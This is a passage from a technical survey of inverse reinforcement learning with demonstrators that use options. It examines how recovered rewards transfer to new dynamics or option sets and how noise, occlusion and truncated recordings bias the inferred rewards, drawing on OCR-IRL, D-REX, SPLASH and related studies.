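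These gaps suggest that policies built from options coped better with the changes than AIRL's single policy did. They don't show that the learned rewards are bad, because a policy trained on the true reward with the ordinary ant might also stumble when the legs are twice as long, and the table doesn't include that control. It also leaves out the results of retraining on each learned reward, which is AIRL's own remedy for such changes.

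Reusing a policy and reusing a reward can give quite different results, and reusing the reward isn't always better. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations and was then tested in 1,000 unseen environments. The table gives the worst loss relative to the expert, multiplied by 100, for two sets of training environments, one in which the environments all differed from one another by about the same amount and one that was an uneven mixture.

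| Method | What it reuses | Equally different | Uneven mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | Policy | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | Reward | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Robust imitation, many environments | Policy | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | Reward | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, most informative environment each time | Reward | 2.86 | 12.63 |

When demonstrations came from a single environment, copying the policy worked better than retraining on the inferred reward. oIRL's demonstrations also come from one environment per task, so its policies could transfer well even if its rewards did not.

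### OCR-IRL's moved goal

*Option Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (OCR-IRL) trains a new policy on its recovered reward in the grid of four rooms from Sutton and colleagues' work on options. The agent starts in the upper left room and receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the goal. With probability 1/3, a move fails and the agent moves at random instead. The goal is first in the corner of the lower right room. OCR-IRL infers a reward from 50 demonstrations by an agent with learned options, and the goal then moves to a random cell in the same room. The results are averages over 20 repetitions.

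The new policy doesn't learn from the recovered reward alone. It learns from a mixture,

R = (1 − α) × true reward + α × recovered reward,

and α = 0.8 gave the fastest learning of the values tried. A reward recovered by maximum-entropy IRL had no effect.

This test measures how much the recovered reward speeds up learning, not whether it matches the demonstrator's. The mixture includes the true reward, so the agent can learn from that where the new goal is. Moving the goal is also the wrong change for testing recovery. It changes the true reward and leaves the dynamics alone, so even a perfect copy of the original reward would favour the old corner.

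A recovered reward can speed up learning by giving the agent hints about which way to go. Suppose an agent walks along a corridor and receives a reward of −1 per step, with no discounting. This true reward is the same in both directions, so the agent has to reach the end before it learns anything. If the reward is instead the advantage of each step, a step towards the goal gives 0 and a step away gives −2, so the agent can learn the direction by trying both. Most of these hints stay correct if the goal moves to another cell of the same room, but many would be wrong if it moved to the room where the agent starts.

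Another of the paper's experiments suggests that OCR-IRL's reward works this way. A car too weak to drive straight up a hill must first build up speed in the valley. The true reward is zero until the car reaches the top or breaks a limit on its position or speed. The learner uses fitted Q-iteration, which improves its estimates of action values in rounds. These estimates normally start at zero, so the first round ranks actions by immediate reward only. With noiseless demonstrations, the recovered reward produced the optimal policy after a single round. It must therefore already have ranked the actions correctly at each point along the way, as an advantage does but the true reward doesn't. Advantages help an agent learn the same task quickly, but they also led an agent to the cold room after the buttons were swapped.

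### Handing an option-wise reward to a learner with other options

A learner with a new set of options can use a shared step reward r(s,a) to calculate the return of each option. It can't do this with an option-wise reward r_ω(s,a), which has no entries for options outside the original set. For example, if turning left at a junction is worth 1 under "go to the office" and −1 under "go to the station", neither figure applies to a learner whose only option is "go to the bakery".

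Reusing the entry of the most similar old option is also risky. In oIRL, each option's reward can contain its own constant and a term that depends on where that option tends to end. A new option that follows the same streets but stops elsewhere would get a bonus based on the old option's endings.

*Option Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gets around the problem by averaging. To compare its result with those of flat methods, it combines the option-wise rewards into one:

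R(s,a) = Σ μ(ω|s) r_ω(s,a), summed over options.

The weight μ(ω|s) is the chance of starting option ω in s. But the demonstrator often passes through s with an option already running, so the chance that ω is running there can be very different from μ(ω|s).

Suppose the commuter leaves home on the office option 90 per cent of the time and on the station option the other 10 per cent, and that neither option can end before its destination. If the commuter did choose again at the junction, μ would give each option a probability of one half. Averaging with μ therefore gives turning left a reward of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, while weighting by the probability that each option is actually running gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The two methods agree if there is only one option or if every option ends after one step, but averaging is least needed in those cases. OCR-IRL could compute the better weights from its first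 stage, which already estimates how often each option is running in each state.

Better weights wouldn't fix the average, though, because it gives each action a single number, and the correct turn depends on the trip. If right turns have the opposite values, the combined reward is 0.8 for left and −0.8 for right, so a flat learner always turns left and never reaches the station.

Averaging also interferes with OCR-IRL's shaping, because the potential U_ω differs between options. Shaping adds a state's discounted potential when the agent arrives and subtracts the potential when it leaves, so the two terms should cancel. With averaged rewards, the first term uses the weights of the previous state and the second uses the weights of the state itself. Suppose the next cell's potential is 10 under one option and 2 under another, and γ = 0.9. If μ is 0.9 and 0.1 in the current cell, the averaged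 potential is 9.2, and arriving adds 0.9 × 9.2 = 8.28. If μ is 0.5 and 0.5 in the next cell, leaving it subtracts 6, or 5.4 after discounting. The agent keeps a bonus of 2.88 that is not in the true reward. Weights based on the running option usually vary between cells too, so they would leave a similar residue.

### What theory guarantees when the dynamics change

For flat demonstrators, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, under a wide class of demonstrator models, no learner can be sure that its reward has the right optimal policies once the transition probabilities differ at all from those in the demonstrations. Suppose a step leads to either of two squares with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 1 for the squares produce the same behaviour as rewards of 2 and 0, because both average 1. If the step always leads to the first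 square in a new environment, it is worth 1 under the first pair of rewards and 2 under the second.

The same work proves that a reward known only up to potential shaping may fail under a different discount factor. Suppose the reward was shaped with γ = 0.9, using a potential of 10 at one square and zero elsewhere. The agent gains 9 for entering the square and receives a penalty of 10 for leaving it on the next step. At γ = 0.9 the penalty is discounted to 9, so the two cancel. At γ = 0.5 it is discounted to 5, so the agent gains 4 from a pointless detour through the square.

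Restricting either the reward or the change in environment makes it possible to guarantee that a recovered reward still works. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies the first restriction, using AIRL's state-only rewards and a condition on the rank of the transition matrix. Rolland and colleagues restrict the change in environment. They prove that rewards inferred from two environments work in a third if and only if watching the expert in the third would reveal nothing more about the reward. In a windy grid of 400 states, watching experts under four different wind patterns never fully identified the reward, but an agent trained on the inferred reward behaved optimally under a new pattern.

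Such conditions assume that the learner knows the expert's policy exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that a reward can fit the expert's behavior almost perfectly and still be wrong. In a two-room version of the paper's example, the expert gets a reward of 1 for each step in the warm room. The buttons do nothing in one training environment and barely have an effect in the other. The expert therefore presses them almost at random, and a reward of −1 for the warm room fits nearly as well as the true one, even though the two environments formally pass the test for identifying the reward.

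In a third environment, one button in the cold room keeps the agent there, the other leads to the warm room, and the agent never leaves the warm room. An agent trained on the wrong reward presses the first button 96 per cent of the time, against 21 per cent for the expert. The expected loss is 4.81. (The paper's printed formula puts the two buttons in the warm room instead, but only this version reproduces its figure.)

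Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with an angle θ that measures how differently two environments constrain the reward. Their bound on the loss in any new environment is proportional to the error in fitting the experts divided by sin²(θ/2), so halving a small angle roughly quadruples the bound. They also give a guarantee for using a reward learned in one environment in sufficiently similar ones. The constants in these bounds are very large, but in a windy grid, the reward transferred better when the wind pushed two experts more strongly in different directions, as predicted.

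Villin and colleagues let the learner choose where to watch the expert. They split the loss in a new environment into two parts. One shrinks with more demonstrations, and the other remains however many there are, because it comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveals. On 100 random mazes, choosing the most informative maze each time worked as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The learner often picked mazes whose goals were walled off, where an expert who wanders at random shows that the ordinary cells are all worth the same.

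### When only the options change

None of these theorems covers options, but Rolland and colleagues' idea can be adapted to them. The adaptation that follows is not a published result. If the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same, shaping remains harmless, and the danger comes from hidden redistribution of reward inside the demonstrator's options.

The recovered reward still works for a new option made by joining old options end to end. A hidden change in the step rewards that adds nothing to the return of option A or option B also adds nothing to the return of A followed by B. The recovered reward may fail if an old option is split. In the earlier example with cells c1 and c2, a learner with an option that leaves at c1 for the side street needs to know which cell carries the penalty.

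This learner can still act by following Lazzati and Metelli's advice to prepare for the least favourable reward that fits the demonstrations. At c1, continuing loses 0.55 if the penalty was at c2, and turning off loses 0.45 if it was at c1. A learner that turns off 55 per cent of the time loses about 0.25 on average in either case, and dividing a fixed total penalty between the two cells can't increase that loss. The 0.25 also measures how much the demonstrations leave undetermined for this use of the reward. Picking an arbitrary reward that fits, as most IRL methods do, risks losing 0.55.

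Lazzati and Metelli find a similar benefit in a simulated road task, where the learner has to estimate how strongly someone prefers one policy to another. The feedback was consistent with any difference from −0.62 to 1.02. Answering with the midpoint, 0.2, gives an error of at most 0.82, whereas using an arbitrary reward that fits the feedback could give an error of up to 1.64. Their algorithm handles comparisons between two policies. Their framework also covers planning in a new environment, but they leave that to other algorithms.

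A brief literature search found no experiment that infers a reward from a demonstrator with one option set and then uses that reward to retrain a learner with another. *Learning Multi-Task Transferable Rewards via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that a policy with sub-tasks adapts quickly to changed dynamics, but this is a change in the world, not in the options. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* transfers learned options to two new mazes, where they speed up learning considerably, but the reward for reaching the goal in those mazes is supplied rather than inferred.

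The missing experiment would need only a grid with a known reward, a demonstrator that crosses each corridor with a single option, and two learners. One learner would get options that join the demonstrator's options together, and the other would get options that stop halfway down a corridor. If the argument above is right, a reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly should let the first learner perform well but could fail for the second. Testing the same reward without options, under new dynamics, might not reveal this difference.

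## What happens when demonstrations are noisy or incomplete?

Most guarantees about recovered rewards assume an exact model of the demonstrator's behavior, but demonstrators make mistakes and recordings have gaps. A demonstrator that uses options can make more kinds of errors than one that chooses an action at every step. How much a missing step matters depends on whether the demonstrator made a decision at that step.

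### Slips, wrong choices and bad timing

A driver heading for a landmark can take a wrong turn, set off for the station by mistake, or drive past the landmark before stopping. In the likelihood, the option's policy π_ω accounts for wrong turns, the policy over options μ for wrong destinations, and the termination function β_ω for stopping too early or too late. If options are fixed skills, only μ depends on the reward, so a learner that attributes a wrong turn to μ wrongly treats the error as evidence about the reward.

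In an invented example, the driver is going north to the landmark, takes one step east, and then goes north again. While following the landmark option, the driver takes a wrong action 5 per cent of the time, and each of the three wrong actions is equally likely. The option ends with probability 0.1 in each cell along the way. At a decision point, the driver chooses a deliberate single step east with probability 0.05 and the landmark option with probability 0.3.

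| Explanation | What has to happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The option continues, the driver errs to the east, the option continues | 0.9 × 0.05/3 × 0.9 = 0.0135 |
| Intent | The option ends, the driver chooses the step east, then chooses the landmark option again | 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.0015 |

A slip is nine times as likely as intent, or 9.6 times counting the cases where the option ended and the driver immediately chose it again. But if the learner assumes an error rate of 0.001, the probability of a slip falls to 0.00027, and intent becomes about 5.6 times as likely as a slip.

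The assumed error rate affects the inferred reward. Suppose that under a rival candidate reward the driver likes the eastern cell and would choose the step half the time at a decision point, compared with 5 per cent of the time under the original candidate. Seeing the step multiplies the odds of the rival over the original by 1.9 if the learner uses the correct error rate, and by 8.6 if it assumes a rate of 0.001. If it models skills as error-free, the factor is 10, because it has to treat every slip as deliberate.

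The learner can estimate the error rate from the demonstrations instead of assuming it. It can also use the direction of unexpected steps to help tell slips from preferences. Slips should scatter over all three wrong actions, while a demonstrator who likes the eastern cell would deviate only to the east.

A wrongly chosen option looks quite different. The driver who sets off for the station may drive there efficiently, so no single step looks like an error. Softmax choice already allows for such mistakes, and they may be the more common kind. Cundy and Filan's best fit to the Wikispeedia players had κ = 0.4 for choosing options and 3.0 for carrying them out. With two alternatives that differ in value by 1, such a player would choose the worse option 40 per cent of the time but take the worse step only 5 per cent of the time. (A habitual detour isn't a mistake of either kind, and averaging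 over more trips won't remove it.)

Mistakes in timing change how many decisions the learner infers. If the learner assumes that the option always ends at the landmark, it must treat an overshoot of one cell as a new choice. If it overestimates how often options end, it can count a single choice as stronger evidence than it is. Suppose the driver starts a ten-step option once and carries it through, and that μ gives this option a probability of 0.5 in every cell under one candidate reward and 0.8 under another. The single choice multiplies the odds of the second candidate over the first by 1.6. A learner that assumes a 10 per cent chance of ending in each of the nine cells along the way also includes the possibility that the driver chose the option again there. Each cell adds a factor of (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8)/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 1.03, which raises the total to 2.1.

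### OCR-IRL's noise test

*Option Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* directly tests noise in demonstrations that use options. The task is Car-on-the-Hill, in which a weak car in a valley must reach the top. The demonstrator has two hand-made options, one for gaining speed and one for driving to the top. Either option can start anywhere and ends exactly when the car reaches that option's subgoal. With probability ε, the demonstrator replaces the option's action with a random one.

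OCR-IRL estimates the parameters of each option's policy from 20 trajectories per option. It then infers a reward, which fitted Q-iteration uses to train a new policy. The results of ten runs are plotted without exact numbers. At every noise level, training on the inferred reward produced a good policy in fewer rounds than training on the true reward. Behavioural cloning became worse as the noise (ε) increased. Its cars took longer to reach the top, and some failed to reach it.

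Cloning handles noisy demonstrations poorly. The paper models each option's action as a normal distribution with a small, fixed spread around an average that depends on the state. If the right action is full acceleration, 4, and a fifth of the actions are random with a mean of zero, the best-fitting average is 3.2. The cloned car then accelerates less than the demonstrator's, in a task where the engine is barely strong enough. A policy trained on a reward can learn to choose 4 if the reward still favours more acceleration.

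The paper attributes OCR-IRL's robustness to its rewards having a more general form than those of earlier methods, which combine hand-designed features. The reported noise test doesn't check that explanation, because it compares OCR-IRL only with the true reward and with cloning. Training a flat IRL method, which doesn't use options, on the same noisy data would also have shown whether the options mattered.

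The demonstrator made errors only within options. It always chose the right option and ended it at the right time. The learner also received the option label at every step, so it never had to infer whether an unexpected action was an error or the start of a new option. The test therefore did not examine whether the learner could segment noisy demonstrations into options.

Segmentation is difficult even without deliberately added noise. Willibald and Lee simulated one four-phase demonstration of a robot pushing a box off a table, and measured the share of time steps that each method assigned to the correct phase. Their own method scored 89.3 per cent. A version of Michini and How's subgoal method scored 41.8 per cent, mainly because it evaluated each action separately and assigned most steps to a subgoal at the end of the recording. Three methods that don't infer subgoals from rewards scored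 between 73 and 79.5 per cent.

Willibald and Lee's method scores a step by the whole path from there to a candidate subgoal. It divides the discounted value of the recorded path by that of the best path, so each wasted step multiplies the score by γ. This should make the method less sensitive to a single ambiguous action, but a slip lowers the score of every earlier step in the stretch. At γ = 0.9, a slip that wastes two steps lowers those scores from 1 to 0.81. With a candidate subgoal just before the slip, the same steps would still score 1, so the scoring somewhat favors a false boundary there. A test with one demonstration can't show how often this would happen.

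### Using noise to rank demonstrations

Noise can also be a source of information. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, introduced D-REX, which adds noise on purpose to work out what a mediocre demonstrator was trying to do. The learner clones the demonstrator's policy and runs the clone many times, replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones. It assumes that more noise means worse performance, which gives it a ranking without asking anyone. It then fits a reward r so that less noisy runs tend to have higher totals. For a better run j and a worse run i, training increases

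exp(Σ_j r) / (exp(Σ_i r) + exp(Σ_j r)),

where each sum covers the states in that run. This is a softmax choice between whole runs. Finally, a new policy learns from the fitted reward.

Brown and colleagues tested D-REX on two simulated robots and seven Atari games. Performance fell almost steadily as they added noise, and the final policy beat the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks. On Half-Cheetah, it scored 973, compared with 188 for the demonstration. The exception was Pong, where it scored −9.5, compared with 14 for the best demonstration. The scores are the best of three training runs, and the Q*bert score came from exploiting a known loophole. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) cautions that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex domains.

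The ranking also can't distinguish good habits from bad ones. If a commuter always walks past the landmark, the clone does too, and noise makes the clone reach the landmark less often. D-REX would then tend to reward reaching the landmark, even if the commuter knows no other route.

#### SPLASH

Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025), in *SPLASH!*, extend D-REX to demonstrations made with options. Their task is a game of capture-the-flag between two teams of two boats, in which each team tries to bring the other's flag home without getting tagged. D-REX learns from short snippets of behaviour, which works for a running robot that repeats the same motion. A snippet of this game may show only attack or only defence, and comparing the two makes little sense. The learner therefore proceeds as follows:

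1. A person controls the boats by pressing keys, each of which starts one of seven hand-written options, such as "attack", "guard" or "retreat". The option runs until the person presses another key.
2. The learner clones the person's policy over options.
3. It runs the clone 100 times at each of four noise levels, from 0.5 to 1. Noise replaces the clone's option with a random one. Runs in which the boats do nothing rank below all the others.
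4. It pairs whole games from different noise levels and discards a pair if the supposedly better game had a worse result or a lower score.
5. It fits a reward with D-REX's formula and two additional terms. One makes the final state of a won game worth more than a starting state, and that of a lost game worth less. The other discourages sudden jumps in reward.

(For lost games, the printed version of the first additional term keeps falling as the final state's reward falls, so it has no minimum. Reversing the comparison for those games would fix this.)

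SPLASH's noise differs from OCR-IRL's because the boats sometimes choose the wrong option but carry out each one correctly. At a noise level of 0.5, the clone follows its own choice 57 per cent of the time, because a random draw from the seven options sometimes matches that choice. As printed, the formula draws a new option at every time step, and the simulation runs at ten steps per second, so a boat would switch rapidly between options. A person who chooses wrongly might instead follow the wrong plan for a minute.

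Crowley and colleagues recorded 50 games between a person and a rule-based opponent, of which the person won 47. They used these games to train two clones with networks of the same size, one that chose options and one that chose the low-level steering actions underneath them. The option clone won 99 of 100 games, with an average lead of 1.89 captures. The steering clone won two and lost by an average of 1.86 captures. The difference is very large, but the option clone started with seven working skills, while the steering clone had to learn how to attack and guard from the recordings.

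Crowley and colleagues withheld the less noisy runs and those with scores above 2 when fitting the reward, then checked whether it ranked better games correctly. In their plots, SPLASH's predictions were closer to the true returns than D-REX's at every level of performance. In a sample game, SPLASH's reward rose when its team captured a flag and fell when the opponents did, while D-REX's was too noisy to show a clear pattern. Removing any of SPLASH's main additions made the reward signal worse.

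The comparison isn't quite even, because SPLASH uses the score (captures for minus captures against) to discard misleading pairs, whereas D-REX uses only the noise levels. The score is also very close to the game's objective, so SPLASH is given much of what it is supposed to learn. It wouldn't have this help in a task without an obvious score.

Crowley and colleagues did not train a policy on the fitted reward either. They ran the cloned policy on real boats on the Charles River in Boston, where it lost one game, won one and drew one. The boats never used the reward, so the games show only that the cloned choices among options carried over to wind, currents and slower steering. Crowley and colleagues nonetheless conclude from the games that SPLASH can learn accurate rewards for tasks of real-world complexity.

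### When steps are missing

Occlusion means the learner sees the demonstrator perfectly in some states and not at all in others. *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes two older ways to deal with it. One compares the demonstrator and the learner only in the visible states. The other fills in the hidden steps by averaging over what might have happened, given what the learner saw.

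With options, the learner can sum over the hidden steps by extending the forward recursion. That recursion keeps one number per option because the state is known. While the demonstrator is out of sight, the learner needs a number G(s,ω) for every pair of state and option. For each hidden step, it computes

G′(s′,ω′) = Σ G(s,ω) P(s′,ω′|s,ω), summed over all s and ω,

where P is the joint transition of state and option. P already averages over actions, so the result accounts for every path the demonstrator could have taken. When the demonstrator reappears, the learner keeps the numbers for the state it now sees and sets the others to zero. In a problem with 500 states and ten options, it has to track 5,000 numbers during a gap instead of ten.

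The environment's transition probabilities no longer cancel, because they differ between hidden paths and different rewards make different paths likely.

The option's multi-step model gives the probability that option ω, started in state s, ends in state s′ after exactly k steps. If options are fixed skills, this model is the same for every candidate reward, so the learner can compute it once. For a gap that contains one complete option, the learner can then calculate the probability of choosing ω and reaching s′ in k steps by multiplying μ(ω|s) by a single probability from the model.

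Suppose the commuter can take the four-step road past the landmark or the short street, which takes two steps on four days out of five and four steps on the fifth. Each step has a reward of −1, and κ = 1. The commuter takes the long road 17 per cent of the time if the landmark is worth nothing and 80 per cent if it is worth 3. An observer who sees the whole walk along the long road should multiply the odds that the commuter likes the landmark by 4.8. If the observer sees only the start and, four steps later, the arrival, the factor is 2.5, because the probability of a four-step walk is 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.2 = 0.33 if the landmark is worth nothing and 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.84 if it is worth 3. If the observer didn't know how long the walk took either, the factor would be 1. Knowing the option's duration therefore provides much of the evidence that would otherwise be lost when the middle of the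 walk is missing.

#### Gaps in taxi routes

Mai, Low and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data*, bridge gaps for a flat demonstrator. They find the weight of getting from the last visible state to the next one by solving a system of linear equations, without listing the paths in between. One system serves every gap in trajectories with the same destination, so the work hardly grows with the number of gaps. (The solution isn't always a probability, as they describe it. If a driver is certain to reach a street and then has a 50 per cent chance of circling back after each visit, the equations give 2, the expected number of visits.)

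One experiment used 1,832 real taxi trajectories in a network of 7,288 road links, with a run of consecutive links removed from each. It measured how well the inferred reward explained the complete trajectories. When each link had less than a 40 per cent chance of removal, bridging the gaps made no visible difference compared with ignoring them. At 90 per cent, bridging was clearly better.

Expectation-maximisation did worse than ignoring the gaps when the gaps were long. To keep the computation manageable, Mai and colleagues filled each gap only with paths of at most five or eight links. In a long gap, these paths misrepresented what the driver could have done or failed to connect the two ends. A learner with options could make the same mistake by considering only short options, or only the most likely segmentation, inside a gap.

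#### Learning to sort onions

Suresh and Doshi (2021), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, handle both hidden steps and an unreliable camera. Camera errors, unlike the driver's slips, are not the demonstrator's mistakes. If the learner knows how often the camera confuses one state with another, it can weight each possible state by how likely the camera's reading would be in that state. It then sums over the possibilities for the hidden and misread steps and looks for the most probable reward, given a prior.

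In the experiment, a robot watched a person inspect onions, throw blemished ones into a bin and put good ones back on a conveyor. The learner had 12 recordings with an average of four hidden states each, because someone else kept walking in front of the camera. About 30 per cent of the camera system's observations were also wrong. The robot then sorted 50 artificial onions with a policy learned by this method, and another 50 with a policy learned by an earlier method based on expectation-maximisation.

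| Result | Suresh and Doshi's method | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Blemished onions in the bin | 23 | 16 |
| Good onions in the bin | 2 | 10 |
| Good onions left on the conveyor | 18 | 15 |
| Blemished onions left on the conveyor | 7 | 9 |
| Share of binned onions that were blemished | 92% | 62% |
| Share of blemished onions that were binned | 77% | 64% |

The difference in the first percentage is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in the second could be. The new method also learned in less than a tenth of the time. It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from summing over the gaps, because the earlier method also uses a different form of IRL, maximum entropy, and doesn't use the same prior.

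The model has five actions: claiming an onion, picking it up, inspecting it, placing it on the conveyor and placing it in the bin. Each lasts many camera frames, so they resemble options that the model treats as single steps. How much a gap in the frames hides about the reward depends on when it occurs. In the paper's example, a frame is blocked as the person puts down an inspected onion, so the robot can't see whether it goes into the bin or back on the conveyor. A gap of the same length while the person was turning the onion over would have hidden much less.

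### When the recording stops too soon

A recording that stops in the middle of an option can bias the inferred reward even if every recorded step is correct. Suppose a demonstrator chooses a two-step option and an eight-step option equally often. A recording starts at a decision point and stops after ten steps. The table lists the times when the demonstrator might start an option.

| Steps already recorded | Chance of a decision then | Would a short option finish? | Would a long option finish? |
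|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.25 | Yes | No |
| 6 | 0.125 | Yes | No |
| 8 | 0.5625 | Yes | No |

Half of the options started at each time are short, so an average recording contains 0.5 × 2.4375 = 1.22 completed short options and 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 completed long ones. Long options make up 38 per cent of the completed options, although the demonstrator chose them half the time. A learner with κ = 1 that counts only completed options would infer that the short option is worth ln(1.22/0.75) ≈ 0.49 more than the long one.

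Longer recordings reduce the spurious gap in value, to about 0.06 with 100 steps. Collecting more ten-step recordings doesn't help, because each has the same bias.

To correct for this, the learner keeps the unfinished option in the likelihood. If the option started in state s, its contribution is μ(ω|s) multiplied by the probability that ω would produce the remaining recorded actions and still be running at the end. An average recording contains 0.47 unfinished long options. Counting them brings the number of long options started to 1.22, the same as the number of short ones. If the last option's label is missing, the learner sums this contribution over all the options that could have been running, as the forward recursion already does.

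A recording that begins partway through an option has the opposite bias. The demonstrator spends 80 per cent of the time in the long option, so a recording that starts at a random moment will usually start during that option. If the learner treated the first recorded step as a fresh choice, it would infer from these first options alone that the long option was worth ln 4 ≈ 1.39 more. The learner can avoid this by starting the recursion with the probability that each option is already running instead of with μ. These probabilities depend on how often the demonstrator chooses each option, so the learner has to recompute them for each candidate reward. If the recording marks where options end, the learner can instead discard everything before the first ending.

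### States and options that never appear

No method of handling gaps in the demonstrations helps with states the demonstrator never visits. OCR-IRL still has to assign rewards there, because fitted Q-iteration may try actions the demonstrator never took. It gives each new state-action pair a weighted average of the rewards of the most similar recorded pairs. An average can't be lower than the lowest reward in it, so a dangerous action next to a well-travelled path gets about the same reward as the path. Designers can add a penalty for unfamiliar pairs, but the penalty reflects their caution rather than the demonstrator's preferences.

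D-REX's noisy runs reach some of these states because random actions take the clone off the demonstrator's path. The learner needs a simulator or a safe environment for these runs, and it learns only that noisier runs pass through such states more often. A further problem, noted in *Imitating the Imperfect*, is that D-REX fixes its reward before it trains the final policy, which may reach states that were not in the data.

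A learner that already knows the demonstrator's options needs demonstrations from fewer states. For example, if it knows how the demonstrator drives to the landmark, it can predict the whole trip from a street where no recording begins. Crowley and colleagues chose demonstrations at the level of options partly because cloning generalises poorly when the data cover too few states.

A demonstrator with options makes fewer decisions, so detecting a missing option takes longer. Suppose an option is worth 3 less than the only alternative. At κ = 1, the demonstrator picks it in 4.7 per cent of decisions. After 60 decisions, or 15 recordings of four decisions each, there is still about a 5 per cent chance that it hasn't appeared. Until it appears, the learner can't distinguish an option the demonstrator dislikes from one the demonstrator doesn't have.

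A more careless demonstrator would settle this sooner, because at κ = 0.4 the same option would appear about once in every four or five decisions (23 per cent) instead of once in 21.
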